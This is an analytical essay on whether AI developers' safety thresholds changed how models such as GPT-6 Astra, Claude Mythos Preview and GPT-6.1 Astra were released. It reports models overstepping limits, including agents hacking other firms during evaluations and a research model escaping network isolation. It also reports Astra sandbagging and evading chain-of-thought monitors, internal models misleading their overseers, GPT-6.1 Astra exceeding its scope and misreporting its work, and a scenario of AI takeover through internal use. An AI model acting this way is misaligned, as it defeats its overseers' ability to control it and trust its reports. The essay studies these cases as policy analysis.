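Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for one of the two cyber levels. A model reaches that critical level if its help makes high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper. Google tested for this with 48 challenges covering skills such as gathering information about a target and staying hidden during an attack. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of many attempts.

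Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public learned about the alert. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the model had come out in late March without a safety report, which critics considered a breach of Google's public commitments. On 16 April, the first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The version updated on 9 May includes the alert.

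The framework required Google to have a response plan, but not to withdraw or restrict the model. Google chose to test its models more often and speed up its work on safeguards. In May, it repeated some of the cyber tests on a new version and concluded that this version was also below the critical level.

The March and May versions each solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges, which Google set at the level of an experienced security professional. The June version solved 6 of 12 on what appears to be the same set. Google's *Gemini 2.5*, the technical report on the series, acknowledged that revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level.

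The two models that followed, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both set off the alert. The second was better at cyber tasks than the first, but Google judged both to be below the critical level, according to the passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The alert may have come early, as a good buffer should. It may also be hard to show that a model has reached the critical level, because that level depends on how much cheaper real attacks would become, which the challenges measure only indirectly. An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right.

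Of the five cases, Gemini is the weakest evidence that thresholds change releases. By Google's account, the alert sped up work on safeguards but did not change which model the public got or when.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product the company had classified as High capability in biology, so it needed adequate safeguards before release.

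ChatGPT agent's test scores were low enough for OpenAI to argue that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI wrote in the system card, a safety report published with the product, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model did no better than its predecessors on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than its predecessors but below the median expert.

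The strongest sign of danger came from tasks that required research. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, asked ChatGPT agent ten very difficult biology questions that depended mainly on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. Seven other experts, who spent a few hours each with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests, thought the model could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience. But they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

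SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent show how easily a tester can underestimate a model. At one point, the agent apparently stopped conducting long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of questions then fell below o3's. A company that wanted a low score could have reported those results without testing further.

OpenAI rated its new product High because of the trend across its models. Earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and a series of small improvements could add up to crossing it even if no single one looked important. OpenAI could have argued against this rating by pointing out that the product was barely better than o3 in many tests. It didn't, which is some evidence that the company took its threshold seriously.

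OpenAI was also well prepared for the High classification. It had described its plans for stronger biology safeguards a month earlier, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), so the classification was probably less of a burden than it would have been without warning.

As with Opus 4, the visible change was in the safeguards that accompanied the release. OpenAI could no longer justify a release just by saying that its models lacked the dangerous ability. It had to show that its safeguards worked. It kept this approach for later models and treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology, again without definitive evidence.

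### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI applied its cybersecurity threshold to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. A model can reach the High level in cybersecurity by automating either whole cyber operations or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test for each skill, and the company set a pass mark for each test:

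- Professional-level hacking puzzles test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses.
- CVE-Bench tests whether it can do so consistently, using real vulnerabilities in web applications.
- Cyber Range tests whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish on a simulated network.

All three tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated network, for instance, lacks the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. OpenAI therefore considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

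GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out High cybersecurity capability and applied the matching safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further and called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), though OpenAI wrote in the system card that it couldn't be certain.

The preceding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency, so OpenAI didn't treat it as High. GPT-5.3-Codex was hardly better on two of the three tests. It did equally well on the hacking puzzles and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from 87%. OpenAI therefore treated similar models on either side of a pass mark differently. But this comparison has only one model on each side, so OpenAI may have had other reasons for becoming stricter. It also chose the pass marks itself.

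In response to the High rating, OpenAI added filters, trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and monitored its use for signs of cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, security researchers who needed fewer restrictions for defensive work could apply to an invitation-only programme. The company also held back full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. Paying users could still use the model through ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tools.

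The threshold therefore seems to have changed both the safeguards and *to whom* OpenAI released some of the model's abilities. The API restriction may also count as a change in *when* OpenAI released them, but this is weaker evidence because companies often stagger launches for commercial or technical reasons.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached Critical, the level above High. It had concluded this only the night before. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

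Because the Critical threshold calls for safeguards even during development, OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model worked as an agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), new Astra models had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before most employees could use them for coding.

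By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra really was Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that asks models to turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI collected 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

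Two days later, OpenAI released the model, first to selected organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get it within days. OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people working on defence.

Astra is the only one of the five models that its developer publicly judged to have crossed a capability threshold, and the only one whose developer acknowledged a delay. OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened its protections. It released Astra 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not published a launch date before the August tests, so nobody outside the company can say how much of that time was delay.

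The cause of the delay is also uncertain, because OpenAI had just had a serious accident. In July, some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra played no part in this, but OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions until late August. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the accident, and the later restrictions on Astra to the possible Critical rating. A company whose agents had just attacked another firm might well have slowed down without any framework. (OpenAI also decided for itself when the paused work could resume, which a later section covers.)

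The framework probably did affect how OpenAI used the time. OpenAI concluded that at this level it had to guard against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. In cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests designed to draw the models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

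OpenAI judged that these safeguards were good enough, but it also disclosed a serious weakness. AI monitors look for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. A threshold works only if tests reveal what a model can do. OpenAI hadn't found Astra doing this unprompted on the tests that led to its Critical rating, and a model that was hiding its abilities would probably not have earned that rating, though the problem might be harder to dismiss with the next model.

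OpenAI's evidence came largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. Its other tests suggested that Astra respected restrictions better than Sol did.

### Safeguards and access changed more often than dates

The table shows what changed in each case, going by what the companies have disclosed.

| Model | Status when the company acted | Safeguards | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
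| Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the threshold | New filters and security | No restriction disclosed | No delay disclosed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early warning only | Faster work on safeguards | No restriction disclosed | No delay disclosed |
| ChatGPT agent | Could not rule out High | Full High safeguards for biology | No restriction disclosed | No delay disclosed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Could not rule out High | Full High safeguards for cyber | Riskier cyber work for vetted users | Full API access held back |
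| GPT-6 Astra | Could not rule out Critical, then confirmed it | Stronger safeguards, including for internal use | Most advanced cyber abilities for testers | Parts of the release delayed |

Developers changed safeguards most often, then access, then release dates, which fits the frameworks' emphasis on safeguards. They restricted access only in the two cyber cases. This may be because defenders have a legitimate use for hacking skills, which gives a company a reason to offer those skills to some customers and not others.

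The pattern is consistent with what Karnofsky expected. He wrote that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, and that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's treatment of Astra six months later is the best counterexample among the five, but it is weak evidence against his view because the delay was a few weeks at most and was partly explained by an accident.

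None of the five cases shows what a company would do if it couldn't get adequate safeguards ready. Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun preparing before they applied their biology safeguards, and OpenAI needed less than a month to satisfy itself about Astra. A threshold that required a year's delay would be a much harder test of whether a company keeps its commitments. Developers have held back other models, such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, when no threshold required it (see the next section).

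Thresholds may also delay safeguards. OpenAI considered its models before ChatGPT agent close to the High threshold, but it activated the full High safeguards for biology only with ChatGPT agent. GPT-5.2-Codex missed one of three pass marks and did not receive the High cyber safeguards, though it did nearly as well as its successor on two of the tests. Without a threshold, a cautious company might have acted sooner in these cases, but a less cautious one might not have acted at all. Thresholds also don't always delay safeguards, since Anthropic protected Opus 4 before it knew whether it had to.

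All five cases come from three companies, so the pattern may not hold at others. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks, so they had no published thresholds of their own to cross. xAI's thresholds are loosely worded, so it might release a model above one of them without breaking a specific promise.

Meta would be a more revealing case than Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, because it has released many of its models as open weights. The other three could respond to a threshold by filtering requests or limiting access. Neither measure works on copies that people have already downloaded, so a threshold would be more likely to affect whether Meta releases a model's weights.

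## Why have developers held models back without a threshold requiring it?

Developers held models back before anyone had published a capability threshold. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, released the full model that November, almost four years before the first frontier safety framework.

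In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had frameworks, but they again withheld models without attributing the decisions to a threshold. These cases give a rough idea of how the two companies behave when no published threshold requires them to hold a model back.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, generally available. In testing, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to these skills. Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws first, so Anthropic gave access to partner organisations that maintain important software, but only for cybersecurity work.

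According to a footnote, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy could hardly have required it on cyber grounds, because Anthropic had dropped the cyber category from version 3.0 that February.

Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview for the risks the policy still covered and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It was less sure about automated AI research, where the threshold is compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed that threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

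A company looking for permission to release could have cited those conclusions. Anthropic didn't, which is weak evidence against a strong safe-harbour effect. It is weak because the policy set no threshold for hacking, so Anthropic couldn't have defended a release by claiming that the model was below one.

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, according to an account that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in October while answering a critic online (reported in *I take responsibility*, Constantin 2026). Amodei thought the wait had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending the company's record and chose the example himself, but the limited release in April is publicly documented.

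Anthropic therefore did roughly what a cyber threshold would have required. It found a dangerous ability, then kept the model from the public until it had safeguards. But it worked out the commitment only after seeing the test results.

A written threshold might even have shortened the delay. Anthropic had a biology threshold before Claude Opus 4, prepared its filters in advance and disclosed no delay. It had no cyber threshold before Mythos Preview and took about four months. The comparison is rough, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than most earlier models and may have surprised the company whatever its policy contained. But a long delay is poor evidence of a strong threshold, since a company may have delayed because it had no threshold to plan around.

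### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and getting it to persist when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

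Jain called OpenAI's bar for safety and alignment "extremely high" but did not cite a score the model had missed or a document where outsiders could look up the standard. The bar is also a different kind of standard from a capability threshold, because it concerns whether a model respects limits, regardless of its abilities.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity may still have played a part. The safeguards for that level had to cover a model's own unauthorised actions, and a successor that strayed outside its scope would have made this coverage harder to achieve. One could therefore argue that GPT-6.1 Astra failed a safeguard that the Critical rating required. But Jain doesn't make this connection in the statement, and OpenAI would have had good reason to mention its framework if the framework had required the decision.

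The decision also came at an awkward time to launch a model with a known tendency to exceed its authorisation. OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model got around its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). A few days before Jain's statement, the company had also disclosed that its models had accessed public information on two US government websites.

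Customers soon had a replacement. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, the AI blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195*. Unless OpenAI publishes its bar, outsiders can't tell whether the new model cleared it or the company lowered it. A published threshold would help them tell, even if it didn't change the first decision.

### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches. It did so because its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

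Amodei's wording suggests that Anthropic relied more on judgement than on a rule. He refers to what the company believes more capable models need, but doesn't cite a clause of the Responsible Scaling Policy or a pass mark for the classifiers. This is the least certain of the three cases because the passage doesn't specify the type of misuse. If he meant hacking, the standard falls outside version 3.0 of the policy, which has no cyber category. If he meant biological weapons, the policy may have contributed to the decision, because Anthropic has had to justify its biology filters in public since Opus 4.

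Johnson's headline and opening run the release pause together with a six-week delay that concerned a different model. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* keeps them apart:

| What Anthropic delayed | Stated reason | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below its standard | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | No date reported |
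| Initial training of its next model | Better security and alignment | January at the earliest, instead of November |

Amodei's claim that no safety or security incident had prompted "this delay" was about the training run. He may have believed the same of the release pause, but the quotation doesn't cover it.

Anthropic also had new models to sell during the pause. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. The blogger mainly objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough, but he accepts that the company did delay its training run. Anthropic had told prospective investors about that delay in a filing on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.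 The filing supports the claim that training was delayed, but it doesn't confirm the pause in releases.

### Other reasons to hold a model back

Recent accidents are the most obvious explanation other than the ones the companies gave. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures from July to September 2026 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had hacked into other organisations during tests. Anthropic found its three cases by going back through 141,000 evaluation runs.

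These accidents can't explain the April decision on Mythos Preview, because the companies disclosed them later. They explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra much better, since its fault resembled the behaviour that had just embarrassed OpenAI. They may also have contributed to Anthropic's November pause, but the connection is loose, because Anthropic's stated problem was with filters against human misuse, while the summer's accidents involved models acting without authorisation.

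Serving costs are another possible explanation, but a weak one for both Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. A very capable model may need too much computing power for its developer to offer it to everyone, and Anthropic left room for other reasons when it attributed its decision on Mythos Preview "largely" to cyber skills. But a company short of computing power would normally sell what it had to whoever paid most, for any use. Anthropic restricted its partners to cybersecurity, which fits its own explanation better. Costs also don't explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra well, assuming that it cost about as much to run as the Astra versions that OpenAI sold before and after it.

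Staff may have pushed their employers towards caution. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, six days before Amodei's essay, drew on more than two dozen sources. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises the sources' claims that some internal models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models. Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to keep their strongest models internal or offer them only for certain uses, such as science and mathematics, but neither had decided to.

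KTVU attributes the halt of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. This is hard to separate from the safety explanation, because researchers run the tests and a company ought to listen when they are worried. Staff pressure would be a separate cause only if leaders thought a model was safe enough but held it back because staff objected. But the employees in Mills's report feared that leaders would put profit ahead of safety.

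A company may also be careful in order to attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that rivals then became much more interested in the practice. In a critical review, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes the approach but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in. If Amodei is right, a company can benefit from a reputation for restraint even when no published threshold defines that restraint.

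Governments had given both companies reasons to be careful by the autumn. US officials had already intervened over the release of Claude Fable 5, and the Democrats had won the House of Representatives in November after promising to prioritise AI regulation. In his essay, Amodei proposed a law and presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its principles. His proposals included blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that wants such a law has an incentive to act as if it already existed. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published a similar appeal for shared safety standards on the same day, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

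Investors' influence is less clear. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay. The rise may not mean that investors reward restraint, because, as the Tech Trenches post points out, a stock index was adding Anthropic at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy regardless of what he had written. New shareholders may want steady product launches, or they may be more afraid of a disaster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a company under pressure to satisfy Wall Street while keeping its safety values.

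Of the three decisions, the one on Mythos Preview is the hardest to explain without a real concern about safety. It came before the accidents became public and months before the share sale, and the restrictions on partners matched the stated danger. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's safety concern and its recent embarrassment were both reasons to hold the model back, and outsiders can't tell from the public evidence how much each mattered. Anthropic's November pause has the most competing explanations and the fewest disclosed details. Zvi's general verdict on Anthropic seems fair here. In his view, the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

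### Judgement, or habits that thresholds built?

Developers in these cases may have relied on their own judgement. Anthropic withheld a model for its hacking skills two months after removing cyber from its policy, so it evidently had a private cut-off for hacking. OpenAI held back GPT-2 without any framework. If judgement explains these decisions, thresholds add little at careful companies, and release decisions depend mostly on who makes them.

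The other interpretation is that the years of threshold policies mattered more. Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview for its hacking skills only because someone had tested for them. By then the company had a standard process for release decisions, which it described in every system card, and it regularly brought in outside testers. Its policy no longer had a cyber category, but staff who had worked under the older versions still knew how to look for dangerous abilities.

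The argument that habit explains restraint is strongest for the November pause. Anthropic built its first classifiers of this kind for ASL-3, and Karnofsky attributes this largely to pressure from the policy. If the company had never built such classifiers, it could not have found them inadequate. So the threshold may have affected a release decision eighteen months after it first brought the classifiers into use, even if no clause required the pause.

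But if this reading credits thresholds with every cautious decision at a company that once published them, no decision could count as evidence against it. A company that sells coding models would probably test their hacking ability even without a threshold, because customers and governments want to know. OpenAI was already releasing a model in stages in 2019, before it had a framework, so the practice can't have come from one.

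If judgement is enough, Anthropic's cyber testing should stay as thorough without a cyber threshold. If the policy sustained the testing, it should gradually weaken once employees no longer have to justify it against a published standard. Two months was too short to tell which is right. It would also be informative if a developer that had never published a framework, such as DeepSeek or Z.ai, withheld a model for similar reasons and explained the tests behind its decision.

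For now, the first reading seems to better explain the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, and the second the tools Anthropic used to make its models safer. Neither fits GPT-6.1 Astra especially well. OpenAI's concern with keeping models within their scope could have come from its framework or its general caution, but the summer's accidents probably contributed at least as much.

### When the model stays in use inside the company

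A developer can still use a model that it withholds from the public. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available inside the company on 24 February, six weeks before announcing that it wouldn't release the model to the public. For the first time, it ran a 24-hour review beforehand to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Some early internal versions still took actions that Anthropic considered problematic.

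*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues against this kind of restraint. The blog belongs to the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. The post, from around the end of June, still counts Mythos as unreleased after four months, although Amodei later said that Mythos-class models were generally released in June.

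A company might use one model internally to help build a more capable one, which then helps build the next. If a model with harmful goals does most of this research, its successors may inherit those goals. By the time one of them is capable of taking over, the company may depend on it too much to stop it. A safety check before public release would come too late, because the mistake would have happened during internal use.

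Delay also has drawbacks in this account. If the public sees only older models, outsiders have less time to understand what AI can do and respond to it. Power becomes more concentrated, because only the company and a few officials can use the best systems. Independent safety researchers have weaker models to study. The author doubts that a limited release to selected partners solves much of this, and concludes that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

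The author concedes that keeping a model from the public probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also stops rivals from using the model to speed up their own research, and the author considers such use plausibly the biggest downside of public release. Delaying a public release might also make it easier to delay internal use later. The author thought Mythos posed little risk of global catastrophe and would have released it soon after training, but called the overall recommendation tentative.

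The argument is much stronger for some dangers than for others. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because attackers might use it to break into other people's systems. Most attackers can't use a model that stays inside Anthropic, so the delay reduced that danger and gave the partners time to fix flaws. The delay did little about what the model might do, or help to build, inside the company. The argument applies better to GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that exceeds its authorisation can also do so while employees are using it, so cancelling the public launch removes only part of the danger.

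Anthropic now accepts some of this. Its spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". By the end of November it had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model. It was about to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to improve the next. Safety and security work is exempt, but Anthropic decides which projects qualify, and some research could plausibly count as both safety and capability work.

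## Do developers change the threshold or the test instead of the release?

A developer that writes its own thresholds can often release a model that seems too capable without openly breaking a promise. It can change the threshold or the safeguards it requires, judge that the model is still below the threshold, or leave the required safeguards so vague that its existing ones satisfy them.

Developers can have good reasons to change a threshold, a test or a required safeguard. They wrote the first thresholds before anyone had seen a model near them, tests are uncertain, and nobody in 2023 could have listed the right safeguards for a model of 2026. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has learned something or is making excuses.

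### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Changes to Anthropic's policy are the easiest to study because the company keeps a public log of them. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist. The promise mattered because a company that already has a model near the next safety level has a reason to define that level leniently.

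Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic explained in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that capability thresholds don't come in neat levels, so it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When Obsolete asked about the missing definition, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was true, but the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to those thresholds, and the current policy didn't include them.

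The second change came on 14 May, eight days before the launch. ASL-3 requires Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft. Before the change, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, including those acting alone. Anthropic (2026) describes this in its public list of policy versions as a minor revision to a footnote.

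The company reasoned that large numbers of people would get weapons advice through a universal jailbreak rather than a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. For its threshold on automating AI research, it was mainly concerned about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

One critic thought the change might be much larger than a footnote suggests. The exclusion covered anyone with access to "systems that process model weights", and Anthropic hadn't said how many employees that included. If it included most of the technical staff, the company might also be more vulnerable to outside criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. The critic also pointed out that ASL-3 security has to last until a model reaches the next level, by which time the weights would be far more valuable to a thief.

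The timing raised a further suspicion. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out the threshold, so if its security already met the old standard, it had no obvious need to lower that standard a week before the launch. The critic suspected that Anthropic had been in breach until it changed the text. There were innocent explanations too, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep, and nobody outside the company could check. (The critic didn't think that slightly weaker security for Opus 4 was very dangerous in itself.)

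A defender replied that a company often learns the most about a risk as the decision approaches, so even an unbiased company would sometimes lower its standard at the last minute. The defender conceded that a biased company would do the same, and that outsiders struggle to tell the two apart. The critic answered that companies publish these policies partly so that others can object in advance, which is hard to do in eight days.

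The defender's suggestion of a short public comment period before a change takes effect seems like a good way to settle this. Waiting a few weeks would hurt a company that needed the change to make its launch date much more than one that had learned something.

Holden Karnofsky's account from inside Anthropic suggests that the official explanation is incomplete. He thought protection against sophisticated insiders was unrealistic in the time available, but Anthropic's published reasons all explained why the protection was unnecessary. A company may reasonably drop a standard it can't meet, but readers of the change log would want to know if difficulty meeting the standard was part of the reason.

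### How Anthropic's thresholds moved

Anthropic has made other changes that eased a requirement or ruled out a stricter reading of one. The table includes the two from 2025.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped the fixed sixfold safety buffer | Nobody could predict the right buffer precisely |
| October 2024 | Allowed six months between full tests, up from three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed testing |
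| March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests first | Thresholds don't come in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | Theft by employees added little to the relevant risks |
| April 2026 | Specified that the AI research threshold means doubling AI progress, not researchers' productivity | The old wording was ambiguous |
| May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | The old wording didn't match the danger |
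| July 2026 | Specified that AI tools don't cross the research threshold if they only offset a slowdown | The threshold should capture dramatic acceleration |

The policy has also become stricter in places. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports. The board must approve every change to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic's spokesperson cited this process when Obsolete suggested the company could revise its commitments at will.

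Anthropic made the October 2024 changes after reviewing its own compliance and finding four breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the autonomy tests that the policy specified. Some tests didn't use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic addressed three of the four breaches at least partly by changing the policy. Each change is defensible, since a three-day delay is trivial and the company had no reliable way to measure the buffer. Anthropic also deserves some credit for volunteering the information. But if a company responds to breaches by amending its rules, its later compliance is less impressive.

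In May 2026, Anthropic changed a threshold whose wording had conflicted with its judgement of a particular model. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" capable teams to make new chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, it acknowledged that on a very literal reading this model and many others already did so, just by making people more productive. It interpreted the threshold as requiring more than that, concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed it, and wrote that it would probably revise the text.

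The new wording makes the threshold harder to cross because a model has to substitute for a type of specialist that may number only in the hundreds worldwide. But it is stricter about harm, since it covers weapons that could cause a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19, while the old wording covered only weapons with effects far beyond that.

Anthropic's interpretation was sensible, because a threshold that any good research assistant crosses does little to identify dangerous models. It also didn't allow a public release, since the company was already withholding Mythos Preview over its hacking skills. Still, a developer that can correct a badly worded threshold can also change one to excuse a model, and outsiders can tell the difference only by judging the substance of each change.

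Whether AI tools cross the research threshold can depend on wording that few people would notice. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its normal pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the normal pace. The tools would have doubled the pace of progress, but they wouldn't have crossed the threshold under the July wording. Anthropic argues that progress in such a case might just continue on its old trend, while the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. It also admits that this has been difficult to define.

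### The grey zone

Developers don't have to change a threshold if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. For instance, more than nine months after releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still hadn't determined whether the model needed its ASL-3 protections.

Karnofsky thinks this undermines the early frameworks' assumption that a developer would recognise serious danger and could then warn governments about it. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. Between those points there may be a long period when a company can't honestly call its models safe, but would seem alarmist if it called them dangerous.

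What a developer does in that period probably depends on what crossing the threshold would require. With Opus 4, Anthropic had filters nearly ready and could release the model with them, so it erred on the side of caution. People at Anthropic generally understood the next level of safeguards to require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within about two years without pausing development or doing something almost as disruptive.

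He writes that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Crossing the threshold would have been very damaging to the company, and he thought the public would gain little from it. He doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. He was arguing for dropping the implied pause pledge when he wrote this, so he had a reason to emphasise the pressure. But an employee also has good reasons not to tell the public that commercial pressure bears on safety tests.

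A threshold with a severe consequence, such as a promise to stop, might restrain a developer that has already concluded its model is dangerous, but it also gives the developer a reason not to reach that conclusion.

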